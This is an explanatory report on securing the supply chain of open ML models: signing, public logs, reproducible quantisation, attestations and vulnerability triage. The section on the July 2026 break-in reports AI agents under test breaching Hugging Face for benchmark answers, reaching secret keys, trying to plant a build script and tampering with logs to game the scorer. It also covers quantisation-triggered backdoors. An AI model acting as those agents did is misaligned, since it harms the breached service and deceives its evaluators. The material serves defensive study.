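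The first check in that demonstration succeeds. The reader has downloaded IBM's model and signed it with a personal account, without IBM's permission, and the signature is still valid. This does no harm in a tutorial, because the reader also enters that account as the expected signer. But a program that accepted any valid signature would treat a stranger's signature the same as IBM's.

An intruder who has changed the firm's template could go further, with these results:

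| The intruder also | Check against the hash on the model card | Check for any valid signature | Check for the firm's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing more | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Updates the hash on the card | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Updates the hash and signs with another account | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Updates the hash and signs with the firm's account | Passes | Passes | Passes |

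Deleting model.sig would be even simpler. A customer who knows that the firm signs every release should treat a missing signature as a failed check, but others would probably load the model without noticing.

The customer also has to find out which signer to expect from somewhere other than the model card, which the intruder may have edited. The firm could put the signer's address in its support contracts and on its own website. Hashes present the same problem, but the customer has to solve it for each release instead of once per publisher. The customer also needs to know which identity provider to expect, meaning the service that confirms who controls an account, because a careless provider might let somebody else register an address that belongs to the firm.

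A signature from someone other than the maker can still be useful if everyone understands what it means. The firm could sign its internal copy of the reward model after approving it, and have the training script verify that signature before each run. This would show that the files hadn't changed since the firm's review, even though the maker never signed them.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

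OMS lets the firm choose how to sign. The traditional way is to create one pair of keys and use it for years. This works offline and needs no outside service, but the firm must keep the private key secret for as long as anyone trusts the pair. A thief who copies the private key can sign any number of models without leaving a record outside their own machine. If the firm discovers the theft, it has to reach everyone who has the public key and persuade them to stop using it. If the firm loses the private key, it has to distribute a new public key, and customers must work out whether the announcement is genuine.

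In 2020 investigators found that intruders had altered SolarWinds' network software while it was being built, and the company then signed the result with its own key. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack as an example of a leaked key, but better protection for the key wouldn't have helped. The contract firm would make the same mistake if it signed weights that somebody had already altered on its training machine.

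Sigstore, a free service for signing software, removes the need to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how it works for models:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and the program creates a new pair of keys.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer's account. It is usually valid for about ten minutes.
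3. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The signature file stores the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry. The program then discards the private key.

The signature remains usable after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

With this method, the firm has to protect the signing account, because someone who tricks an employee into giving away the login can sign as the firm until it regains control. A dishonest or hacked identity provider or certificate authority could also vouch for the wrong person. The firm can't sign while the service is down. The signer's address stays in the public log permanently, and an employee's personal address is a poor choice anyway because the employee may leave.

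The contract firm would probably do better with Sigstore, because a company of four or five people is more likely to lose a signing key than to lose control of a well-protected account. The firm could create an account only for releases, require a physical security key to log in, and set up an alert for any new log entry under that account's name. A firm that has to sign without an internet connection would need a long-lived signing key, preferably stored in a hardware device that signs files without revealing the key.

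### The case for a public log, and its main weakness

In *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who uses open models faces serious supply-chain risks, including an attacker replacing a model with malware and a publisher training on poisoned or restricted data. They explore how Sigstore could make the supply chain more transparent by letting publishers sign their models and prove facts about their datasets.

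If a thief signs a model with the firm's account, the log makes public a signature that would otherwise stay hidden, and the firm can see it. Investigators can later list everything the account signed during the theft. A rogue insider who can use the account can still sign a model as the firm, although Sigstore suggests that the log prevents this. The log only makes the signature visible to anyone who looks, so a firm that never checks it gets little of this benefit.

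Sigstore also has to guard its log against rewriting. It hashes the log's entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had saved an earlier one could detect the change. Proving that the log contains a given entry takes one hash per level of pairing. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof is smaller than a kilobyte.

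A log entry identifies the signer but not where a downloader got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two sites, the signatures will be identical. This mostly helps the contract firm, because its customers can verify a copy from any mirror. But they can't tell from the signature whether the file came from a site they never meant to use.

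The most serious objection is that a malicious publisher can sign too. Mir2k, who hid a Windows program in two GGUF models, could have signed both and then signed the later template that started the program. Every check would have passed, and the log would have recorded each step accurately. An honest publisher's model would also pass if it contained a backdoor from poisoned web text.

The Coalition for Secure AI answers that people can stop trusting an identity once it has made a false claim. That deters IBM or NVIDIA, which would lose a reputation built over years, but it hardly deters somebody who can open a new account in five hours, as the publisher of the fake Llama model did. So a signature helps most when the downloader already has a reason to trust the signer. The publisher's record provides that reason for the firm's base model. A signature on a reward model from an unknown username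 would only show that the same unknown person controlled each release, which has some value for updates but doesn't make the first download any safer.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites NVIDIA's July 2025 statement that it signs all the models it publishes there. IBM announced in October 2025 that it had signed its Granite 4.0 models.

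Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has probably only run a trial of OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) first describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but later calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, an author uploaded a model in the usual way, and Kaggle signed it in the background using the author's Kaggle identity. Users then saw a "signed" label on the page.

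This would be convenient for a small publisher, but the signature protects the files only from the upload onwards. A label that omits the signer's name could also mislead people. Open-OSS, the account that published the fake Privacy Filter in May 2026, would have received a "signed" label too, because it had uploaded the files. OpenSSF argues that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor, but this is true only of users who read the signer's name and know which name to expect.

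Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face, the most relevant hub for the contract firm. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that signing a complete release is rare on open hubs but gives no figure. The firm should therefore expect many base models to be unsigned. For those, it can compare the files with a hash from the publisher's own website, if one is posted there, and pin the commit.

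Few people check the signatures that do exist. In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that checking a signature when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Red Hat sells a tool that automates the check on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The tool verifies a model before the program that uses it can start, but only if an administrator has marked that program for checking. Common loaders such as Transformers and llama.cpp don't appear to check signatures by default. Most people who download the contract model will therefore never verify it unless the firm tells them how, so the model card should include the exact command.

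Signing eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model only for downloaders who verify the signature and name the right signer, although the Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing "completely" eliminates this risk.

### What signatures would have shown in the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to a benchmark OpenAI had given them on finding and exploiting software flaws. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on a Hugging Face machine that processed datasets, and continued the attack from there.

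*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents reached an internal database, production systems, a secret object containing 136 keys, and a small number of source-code repositories. They also obtained write permissions. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) adds that they tried to insert a malicious build script, which a security policy blocked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that the hub runs). The later timeline is firmer, concluding that the attack affected no customer-facing models or datasets other than five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently connected with the benchmark.

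This is probably right, since altering models would not have helped the agents find the answers. But almost all the evidence comes from the company that suffered the break-in, and it depends on which actions that company could recover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an outside investigation but did not set out to check the files on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI to understand how the agents behaved. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to trick the benchmark's scoring program. Those weren't necessarily Hugging Face's logs, but the attempt is a good reason to want evidence that an intruder on the hub can't edit.

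Publisher signatures would have provided such evidence for some models. If a publisher had signed a model before 9 July, anyone could have downloaded it on 14 July and checked whether the files were still the ones the publisher had signed, whatever the agents had done inside the hub. The contract firm could have checked its base model without a signature, by comparing the hub's files with the hashes it had recorded earlier. Signatures would have helped new downloaders most, because they had no earlier copy to compare.

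Signatures would not have prevented the break-in or revealed the stolen credentials. The dataset that let the agents in was malicious from the start, so its uploader could have signed it. A signature also doesn't show that a release is the latest one. An intruder with write access could have replaced the firm's release 2.1 with release 1.1, which the firm had signed before it learned about the poisoned clauses. Customers who checked only the signer would have accepted the older release. To detect the swap, they would also have needed to check the version number against the firm's own website.

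The result might have been worse if the hub had signed models for their authors, as in the Kaggle prototype. According to Intelliway, the agents found a private key among Hugging Face's secrets and used it to create valid access tokens at will. It isn't clear what those tokens allowed. But if a hub vouches for its users' identities, an intruder who stole the key it uses to do so could obtain a genuine certificate in any publisher's name, and an altered model would pass even a check for the right signer. The false signature would still appear in Sigstore's log, where a publisher who had set up an alert could find it. A publisher who signed through an account unconnected to the hub would not have been exposed to this attack.

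## Tying quantised and merged copies to the signed original

The contract firm's signature covers only the files it published, and many people will run versions made by others. A volunteer might download the 16-gigabyte weights, make a 3-bit copy for old laptops and post it under another account. Another person might publish an adapter, a small add-on to the firm's weights, for employment contracts, and a third might merge the contract model with a tax model by averaging their weights. Each new file has its own hash, so the firm's signature doesn't match it, and users can't easily tell whether its maker changed anything else.

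### What quantisation does

Quantising a model means storing each weight as a small whole number, or code. Each block of weights shares a scale, and multiplying a code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.312 becomes code 3, and the model uses 0.3. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so the quantising program searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest error. Many publishers also supply a calibration file, which they make by running the model on sample text and recording which weights matter most. The program then prioritises accuracy for those weights.

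The search makes the result sensitive to tiny differences. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.25 is halfway between codes 2 and 3. A slightly larger scale gives 2 and a slightly smaller one gives 3. Two honest people who quantise the same weights can therefore produce different files.

### Missing build records in 198 popular copies

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai measured how many quantised copies an outsider could re-create exactly from what their publishers disclose. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and examined one file from each of the 198 that contained GGUF weights. For each file, they checked whether an outsider could get the full-precision weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantising program's version and how the program was built. None of the 198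 met all the conditions.

All 198 repositories lacked a full build record, which would give the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings. GGUF has no field for these, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Only nineteen model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the usual quantising program, and only one gave some of the build settings. The full-precision weights and any calibration file were publicly available for 148 repositories, although this count accepts the parent model's weights even when the copy comes from a fine-tuned version.

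The result concerns records, and it understates how reproducible the copies are. For 44 of the files, Liu and Tsai did not establish that the build settings affect the output. They also found that someone could have re-created at least three of the 198 by guessing the settings.

### Re-creating eight files

To find out which details mattered, Liu and Tsai tried to re-create eight files from four Qwen repositories. They chose a publisher who discloses more than most, including the full-precision weights, the calibration files and the llama.cpp release. They counted a file as re-created if the data in every tensor matched exactly.

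| Information used | Re-created on an x86 computer | Re-created on an Arm computer |
|---|---|---|
| What the model card discloses | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe and the floating-point setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe lists the format of each tensor. A model card may give only "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard 4-bit preset, but this publisher had stored 75 to 100 tensors of the newer models in other formats, so the preset's name isn't enough to reproduce the recipe. Anyone can copy the recipe from the header of the finished file.

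The floating-point setting controls when the computer rounds. Suppose a calculator that keeps three significant digits works out 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. By default, compilers for Arm processors often produce code that rounds once, which is called contraction, while the x86 builds of recent llama.cpp releases round twice. The difference is usually harmless, but it can make the search choose a different scale. With contraction off, both kinds of computer produced identical 4-bit files. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

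The file that failed everywhere came from an older release, which adapts the quantising code to the processor it is built on. None of six build configurations matched the file. The two extra failures on Arm were trivial, because one tensor in each file stored zeros differently but the numbers were the same.

A publisher has to release the calibration file itself, with its hash, because a regenerated file may not produce the same model. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published file exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

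This trial was small and mostly covered one model family and one publisher. Once the recipe was known, an IBM Granite model quantised by the same publisher also matched exactly. The evidence is enough to conclude that recent llama.cpp files are reproducible if the publisher records a few more facts, but other quantising programs, especially those that run on graphics cards, may behave differently.

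### Why signing the copy is not enough

The volunteer who made the 3-bit copy could sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if the volunteer had planted a backdoor while quantising. Comparing the hashes of the original and the copy can't show that one came from the other, so a verifier has to quantise the original again and compare the result with the copy.

Liu and Tsai propose that anyone who quantises a model sign a manifest listing the inputs, including the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build settings, and other parts such as the tokenizer and chat template. Independent volunteers would then re-create the quantised file and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a public log. Ordinary users could read the log without repeating the work.

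If the build settings are unknown, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Two legitimate builds of a model with 1.5 billion parameters differed in 0.22% of their weights, by very small amounts. A verifier who has to tolerate such differences can miss malicious edits, and Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed edits could pass undetected. A few well-chosen edits can have a greater effect. By slightly adjusting the numbers for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change, although an exact comparison would have done so immediately.

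### How many spot checks would be enough

A verifier might hope to save work by re-creating only a random sample of a file. Suppose the file has 10,000 units and somebody has altered 10 of them. If the verifier checks 3,000 units, the chance that any one altered unit escapes is 0.7, and the chance that all ten escape is about 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or 2.8%. Liu and Tsai give a simpler rule for a 95% chance of detection:

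checks needed = (total units ÷ altered units) × 3

The rule gives about 3,000 checks here. It is slightly cautious, since 2,590 would be enough.

| Altered units among 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Spot checks work worst against an attacker who changes very little, as in the "hot" example. They also save less than they seem to. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million units, and catching a change to 100 of them would take roughly 810,000 checks. With ordinary hashes, the verifier would still have to download all 14 gigabytes of the original to confirm that the inputs were genuine, and might as well then re-create the whole file.

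### Attacks that survive an exact match

An exact match shows that somebody quantised the named weights honestly, but the result may still be unsafe, because an attacker can prepare the original so that honest quantisation makes it dangerous. Rounding discards information, so many slightly different originals produce the same 4-bit file. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) exploited this to build models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved as GGUF files.

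Egashira and colleagues tested three language models and nine GGUF formats. The gap between the full-precision and quantised versions reached 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. The published attack code didn't work when Liu and Tsai tried it on a model with half a billion parameters, but they describe that run as preliminary.

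A malicious calibration file could also bias the quantised copy. The manifest would still identify the file, and re-creating the copy would still produce a perfect match, because neither check tests whether the file is safe. These attacks are another reason for the firm to test the 4-bit copy separately, even if it made that copy itself.

### Signed claims about a release

The manifest for a quantised copy is an attestation about one step. Tan and colleagues would have publishers sign claims about the whole release in addition to the record of the training run. An automatic gate at the receiving organisation would then compare the claims with evidence before letting the model in:

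| Claim about the release | What the gate can check |
|---|---|
| These are the publisher's exact files | Hashes and signature |
| The format can't run code on loading | The format itself |
| There is no custom loader or converter | A scan for scripts |
| A file scanner found nothing harmful | The scan report and the scanner's version, plus a new scan |
| The model passed basic tests | The test summary and its hash |
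| The model needs only certain permissions | Limits on its access to files, the network and the GPU |

In the worked example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing and how to fix it, such as by converting the model to a safer format. If the organisation then loads the model in isolation and the model tries to start a program or open a network connection, the gate can block it.

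Quarantine is the right default because honest publishers leave out so much information. A gate that required a full build record would have quarantined all 198 of the popular GGUF copies, and staff who face that many exceptions tend to start approving them unread. Tan and colleagues plan to measure this burden, along with delays and false alarms. Most of the claims also rest on trust in the publisher, because the gate can't check whether the publisher ran the tests properly.

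### Valid evidence with a piece missing

A dishonest publisher could pass such a gate by submitting only the evidence that looks good. Miao, Dai and Li (2026), in *H-CRSPV*, study this problem with a base model merged with two adapters. For each weight, the calculation is roughly:

merged weight = base + a × (change from adapter A) + b × (change from adapter B)

If the base weight is 0.500, the changes are 0.040 and −0.010, and a and b are both 0.5, the merged weight is 0.515. The program then rounds the result and puts it in the right place in the output file. A publisher could tamper with the rounding or the placement and still submit valid proofs, as long as they covered only the addition.

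In Miao and colleagues' system, the owner of the release registers a list of required checks before anyone submits evidence. The publisher can choose later how to prove each item, which is what "late-bound" means in the paper's title, but can't change the list. Several computers independently work out which proofs the list requires and reject a release if any are missing, before examining the proofs themselves. The researchers made 36 merged models with a missing or outdated step. All 36 loaded normally and passed a conventional check of the submitted evidence, but the new system rejected them all. It accepted all six honest releases.

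A plain fixed checklist and repeating the whole merge both did equally well at this. The checklist took 0.8 milliseconds per release, compared with 6.3 for the more elaborate system, and repeating the merge was also faster overall for this small job. The more elaborate system reduces downloads when several parties have to approve a large model. In one test, four computers downloaded about 10 megabytes in total, compared with 12.4 gigabytes for repeating the merge. The system still relies on the owner to register the right list, and on outside observers to challenge false statements that a group of signers has approved.

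The contract firm needs only the checklist. If it publishes a merged model, it can list each parent model's hash and share of the merge, the software and the rounding method, and sign only once every line is filled in. For an adapter that users load alongside the base model instead of merging, the signed record should include the base model's hash so that customers can check that the two belong together.

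### A draft standard for the whole chain

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and anyone may submit a draft to it. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of five signed records, each containing the hash of the one before:

1. the training data
2. the full-precision weights
3. the quantised copy, if there is one
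4. the deployment on a particular machine
5. each answer the model gives

A customer could start from a single answer and follow the hashes back to the training data. The last two records suit a company that hosts its own model. The contract firm's customers run the model themselves, so the firm could sign only the first three.

The quantisation record would contain the hashes of the original, the copy and the quantising program, and the size of the rounding error in each layer. Verifiers would reject a copy with unusually large errors. This is better than no link, but weaker than re-creating the copy. As Liu and Tsai point out, the program's hash identifies it but doesn't show how to build an equivalent on another computer, and the draft doesn't require the calibration file. Small targeted edits could also stay within the error limits. Sharif cites the attack with the 88.7% success rate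 as a reason for the draft, but the limits would probably miss it because the rounding in that attack is done correctly.

The draft is one person's submission, and no IETF group has adopted it. The March version expired on 2 October 2026, although Liu and Tsai list a newer one dated 26 August. A small firm can borrow the idea of linking each record to the previous one by its hash, but it shouldn't build tools around the draft's exact format yet.

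### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Re-creation works for quantising and merging but not for training, because even honest repeats of a training run give different weights. It also requires the publisher to release every input. Two other methods can cover training or keep some inputs private.

Trusted hardware is a processor that runs a program in a sealed area, which even the machine's owner can't read or alter, and signs a report of what ran there. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics card to produce such reports for language models. Its software hashes the model and data as they enter the sealed area, carries out the fine-tuning or quantisation, and hashes the result. Training reads its data from an ordinary disk in random order, so the software uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order. The processor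 then signs all the hashes together.

A customer who accepts the report has to trust Intel and NVIDIA instead of the contract firm. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, and attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. The report also proves only that a particular program ran, so if the 40,000 clauses contained poisoned text, the hardware would still certify a model trained on them.

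Researchers disagree about whether the method is practical for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that training entirely inside trusted hardware is too slow even for small models, and that larger ones don't fit in the hardware's memory. The paper suggests recording the training in blocks that an auditor can check one by one. The low overhead in the H100 tests probably depends on a graphics card that can join the sealed area. A small firm could rent such a card from Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure instead of buying one.

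A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a firm like the one in the example could use such a proof to show that it trained its model from a public base, using a declared method and only data from a dataset it had committed to in advance.

Proving every training step is extremely slow, so *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only the model's score on a test. The developer commits to a set of weights, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score those weights achieve. Because the developer commits before seeing the questions, they can't tune the model to the test. But the proof doesn't show how the model was trained, and it applies to a rounded copy of the weights, so it too needs a link between the copy and the original.

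| Method | What a successful check proves | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-creation | The file is the exact output of the named inputs | One repeat of the quantisation, on an ordinary processor |
| Trusted hardware | A particular program turned these inputs into this output | Chantasantitam and colleagues: less than 11% extra for common operations |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The committed weights achieve this score | Liang and colleagues: 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, counting only the main operations |
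| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The developer followed the declared training method | About 15 minutes per training step for a small image network, in earlier work that Liang and colleagues cite |

In *EnclaveX* (2026), producing the hardware's signed report took about 1.2 seconds with an NVIDIA H200, roughly 1% longer than the hardware's own basic check.

If the firm trains on 16 clauses at a time, one pass through the 40,000 clauses takes 2,500 steps. At 15 minutes per step, the proof would take 26 days. The 15-minute figure is for a small image network, so a model with 8 billion parameters would take far longer. Proving a score is feasible but of little use to this firm, because anyone can download its model and run the test. Trusted hardware is the only one of these methods that could realistically cover the firm's training today. It would mainly interest customers who doubt the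 firm's word about its data, and a small firm can reasonably wait until one of them asks for it.

### What the contract firm can publish now

The most useful step is for the firm to make its own quantised copies, so that fewer people depend on a stranger's. IBM already does this for its Granite models. An automated process described in IBM's *gguf* converts the official weights, quantises them, checks that each copy runs, and publishes the results under IBM's own account. The project page also lists the llama.cpp builds that worked for most models, including b9850 for the Granite 4.2 language models. The build number alone isn't enough for an exact re-creation, so the contract firm should go further and publish a build record like this one, in which the hashes are invented:

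| Entry | Value for the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|
| Signed original | weights.safetensors, SHA-256 4be07d… |
| Full-precision GGUF | SHA-256 a71e5c…, with the converter's version |
| Quantising program | llama.cpp release b10448 |
| Build | Compiler and version, x86 processor, contraction off |
| Recipe | Q4_K_M, with a list of every tensor's format |
| Calibration file | SHA-256 6fd03b…, included in the release |
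| Finished copy | SHA-256 c92a17… |

The full-precision GGUF matters because the quantising program reads that file, not the safetensors original it was converted from. Liu and Tsai re-created this conversion exactly in the one repository where they tried it. The firm could publish one fewer file by leaving out the calibration file, but the 4-bit copy might lose some quality, so the firm should first compare copies made with and without calibration on its contract tests.

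Before signing, a second person should re-create the copy from the record on another computer and compare the tensors. This takes little effort and would reveal a forgotten setting or any changes an intruder had made to the file on the first machine. The firm can then put the 4-bit copy, the calibration file and the build record in the release folder with the original, and sign everything together.

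Other people will still make their own versions. The firm can use its model card to ask them to publish the same record, and can tell paying customers that it supports only the copies it has signed.

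## Deciding what to fix first, and withdrawing a published model

After release, the contract firm will keep learning about faults in its model from its own scans, its customers and the makers of its components. Sotiropoulos suggests that an open-access provider publish an email address for fault reports and promise to respond within 48 hours. A firm of four or five people can answer an email that quickly, but it can't fix everything at once. It therefore sorts faults into severity tiers (critical, high, medium and low), which determine how urgently it must fix each one.

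In the guide's chatbot scenario, the organisation patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. Oddly, the scenario has no deadline for high-severity vulnerabilities. An open-access provider sets its own limits, fixing critical and high-severity vulnerabilities first and deciding case by case about the rest.

### How a software flaw gets its score

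Most organisations take the tier from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower but above zero is low. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, an analyst answers eight questions. The table shows the answers for an invented flaw in a model-loading library, which runs an attacker's code when somebody opens a malicious model:

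| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How does the attacker reach the software? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | Yes, open the model | 0.62 |
| Does the harm cross into a separately protected system? | No | Changes the formula |
| How much secret data could leak? | High | 0.56 |
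| How much data could the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| How badly could the attacker disrupt the system? | High | 0.56 |

The calculation is then:

```
harm  = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87
ease  = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, rounded up to 8.8
```

The flaw is high. If it worked without any action by the user, it would score 9.8 and be critical.

Experts often disagree about the answers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compared its answers for 40 flaws with those of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. The two agreed on 261 of 320 answers, or 81.6%, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026). For one flaw, VulnCheck rated the attack's complexity high and NVD rated it low. That difference alone would lower the 9.8 above to 8.1, from critical to high, and could change the firm's deadline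 from two days to the one it sets for high-severity flaws.

### Severity and the chance of an attack

CVSS measures how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, but not whether anyone will try. Rapid7's *Accelerating Attack Cycle* (2026) reports confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed flaws with CVSS scores of 7 or more in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities, in which each flaw has a CVE number, grew by 48,150 entries in 2025.

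Two kinds of evidence can help a firm judge the chance of an attack. One is EPSS, a forecast that 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes as a modelled probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The other is a list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA keeps an official list, and VulnCheck keeps a longer one.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, and either figure is about twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, equal to about 1.4% of its CVE count. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams set priorities by evidence of attacks, exposure and likely business impact, as well as by vulnerability score.

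Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculated the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of the year by the number of CVEs published in the same months. The result is not the chance that attackers will use a particular new flaw, because some of the 495 were older flaws and attackers may yet exploit many of the new ones. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total without any change in the software.

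The number of attacks is also growing, even though the percentage is steady. If VulnCheck counted the same way all year, its list grew by about 83 flaws a month until June and by nearly 200 a month afterward. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in CVEs to people searching for flaws with AI. Those flaws don't seem unusually dangerous so far, since Garrity found attacks on 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

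### The guide's deadlines in a year of 100,000 flaws

A 48-hour deadline is too long for some flaws. In Garrity's data, 23.43% of the exploited flaws were under attack on or before the day they were published. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November, attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers.

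For most other flaws, the deadline is stricter than it needs to be. The median exploited flaw in Garrity's data took 80 days to reach VulnCheck's list, down from 120 in 2025, and most flaws never reach it. Few organisations patch as fast as the guide proposes. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, which is longer than any of the guide's limits.

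In June 2026 the US government chose deadlines that don't depend on the CVSS score. CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others. The rule asks whether CISA's list includes the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them full control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations, which reduce to this:

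| Reachable from outside? | Can attackers automate it? | Not on CISA's list | On CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days, or 3 for full control |
| Yes | No | 60 days, or 14 for full control | 14 days, or 3 for full control |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days, or 3 for full control | 3 days |

Where a listed flaw gives full control and has a three-day limit, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

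The contract firm could use this table for its website, but the table works less well for the training machine. The invented loader flaw scores 8.8, but outsiders can't reach that machine and probably can't automate the attack, because somebody at the firm has to choose to open the model. Under the table's rules, the firm could wait until the next major upgrade to fix the flaw, even though opening strangers' models is part of its normal work. The firm should treat any program that opens outside files as reachable by outsiders.

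CISA's list is also incomplete. VulnCheck runs real but expendable machines to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks there on 61 newly exploited flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its own list is free. In the same six months, VulnCheck added 28 flaws in AI products to that list, including flaws in tools for building models, which makes the list relevant to a model publisher.

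On balance, the guide's advice to open-access providers has held up better than its fixed deadlines. A small firm can't fix every low-risk flaw within 30 days when the number of flaws doubles in a year. It should still review medium-risk flaws every few weeks, because some become public before anyone fixes them. Since 26 October, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have handled reports of low- and medium-risk flaws in public so that more people can help.

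### When the newest version was the harmful one

For a few hours on 24 March 2026, people who updated LiteLLM promptly were worse off than people who didn't, because attackers had compromised the package. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to a break-in five days earlier at Trivy, the security scanner that can also produce software inventories. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy when building releases, which let the attackers obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main site for Python packages.

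The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The later version included a .pth file, which Python can run whenever it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. At 11:48, researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack because the malware started so many copies of itself that it crashed their machine.

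Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* estimates the exposure at about three hours, while VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports LiteLLM's own, more cautious window of 10:39 to 16:00. At the usual rate of 3.4 million downloads a day, there would be about 425,000 downloads in three hours, although many were probably of older versions that users had pinned.

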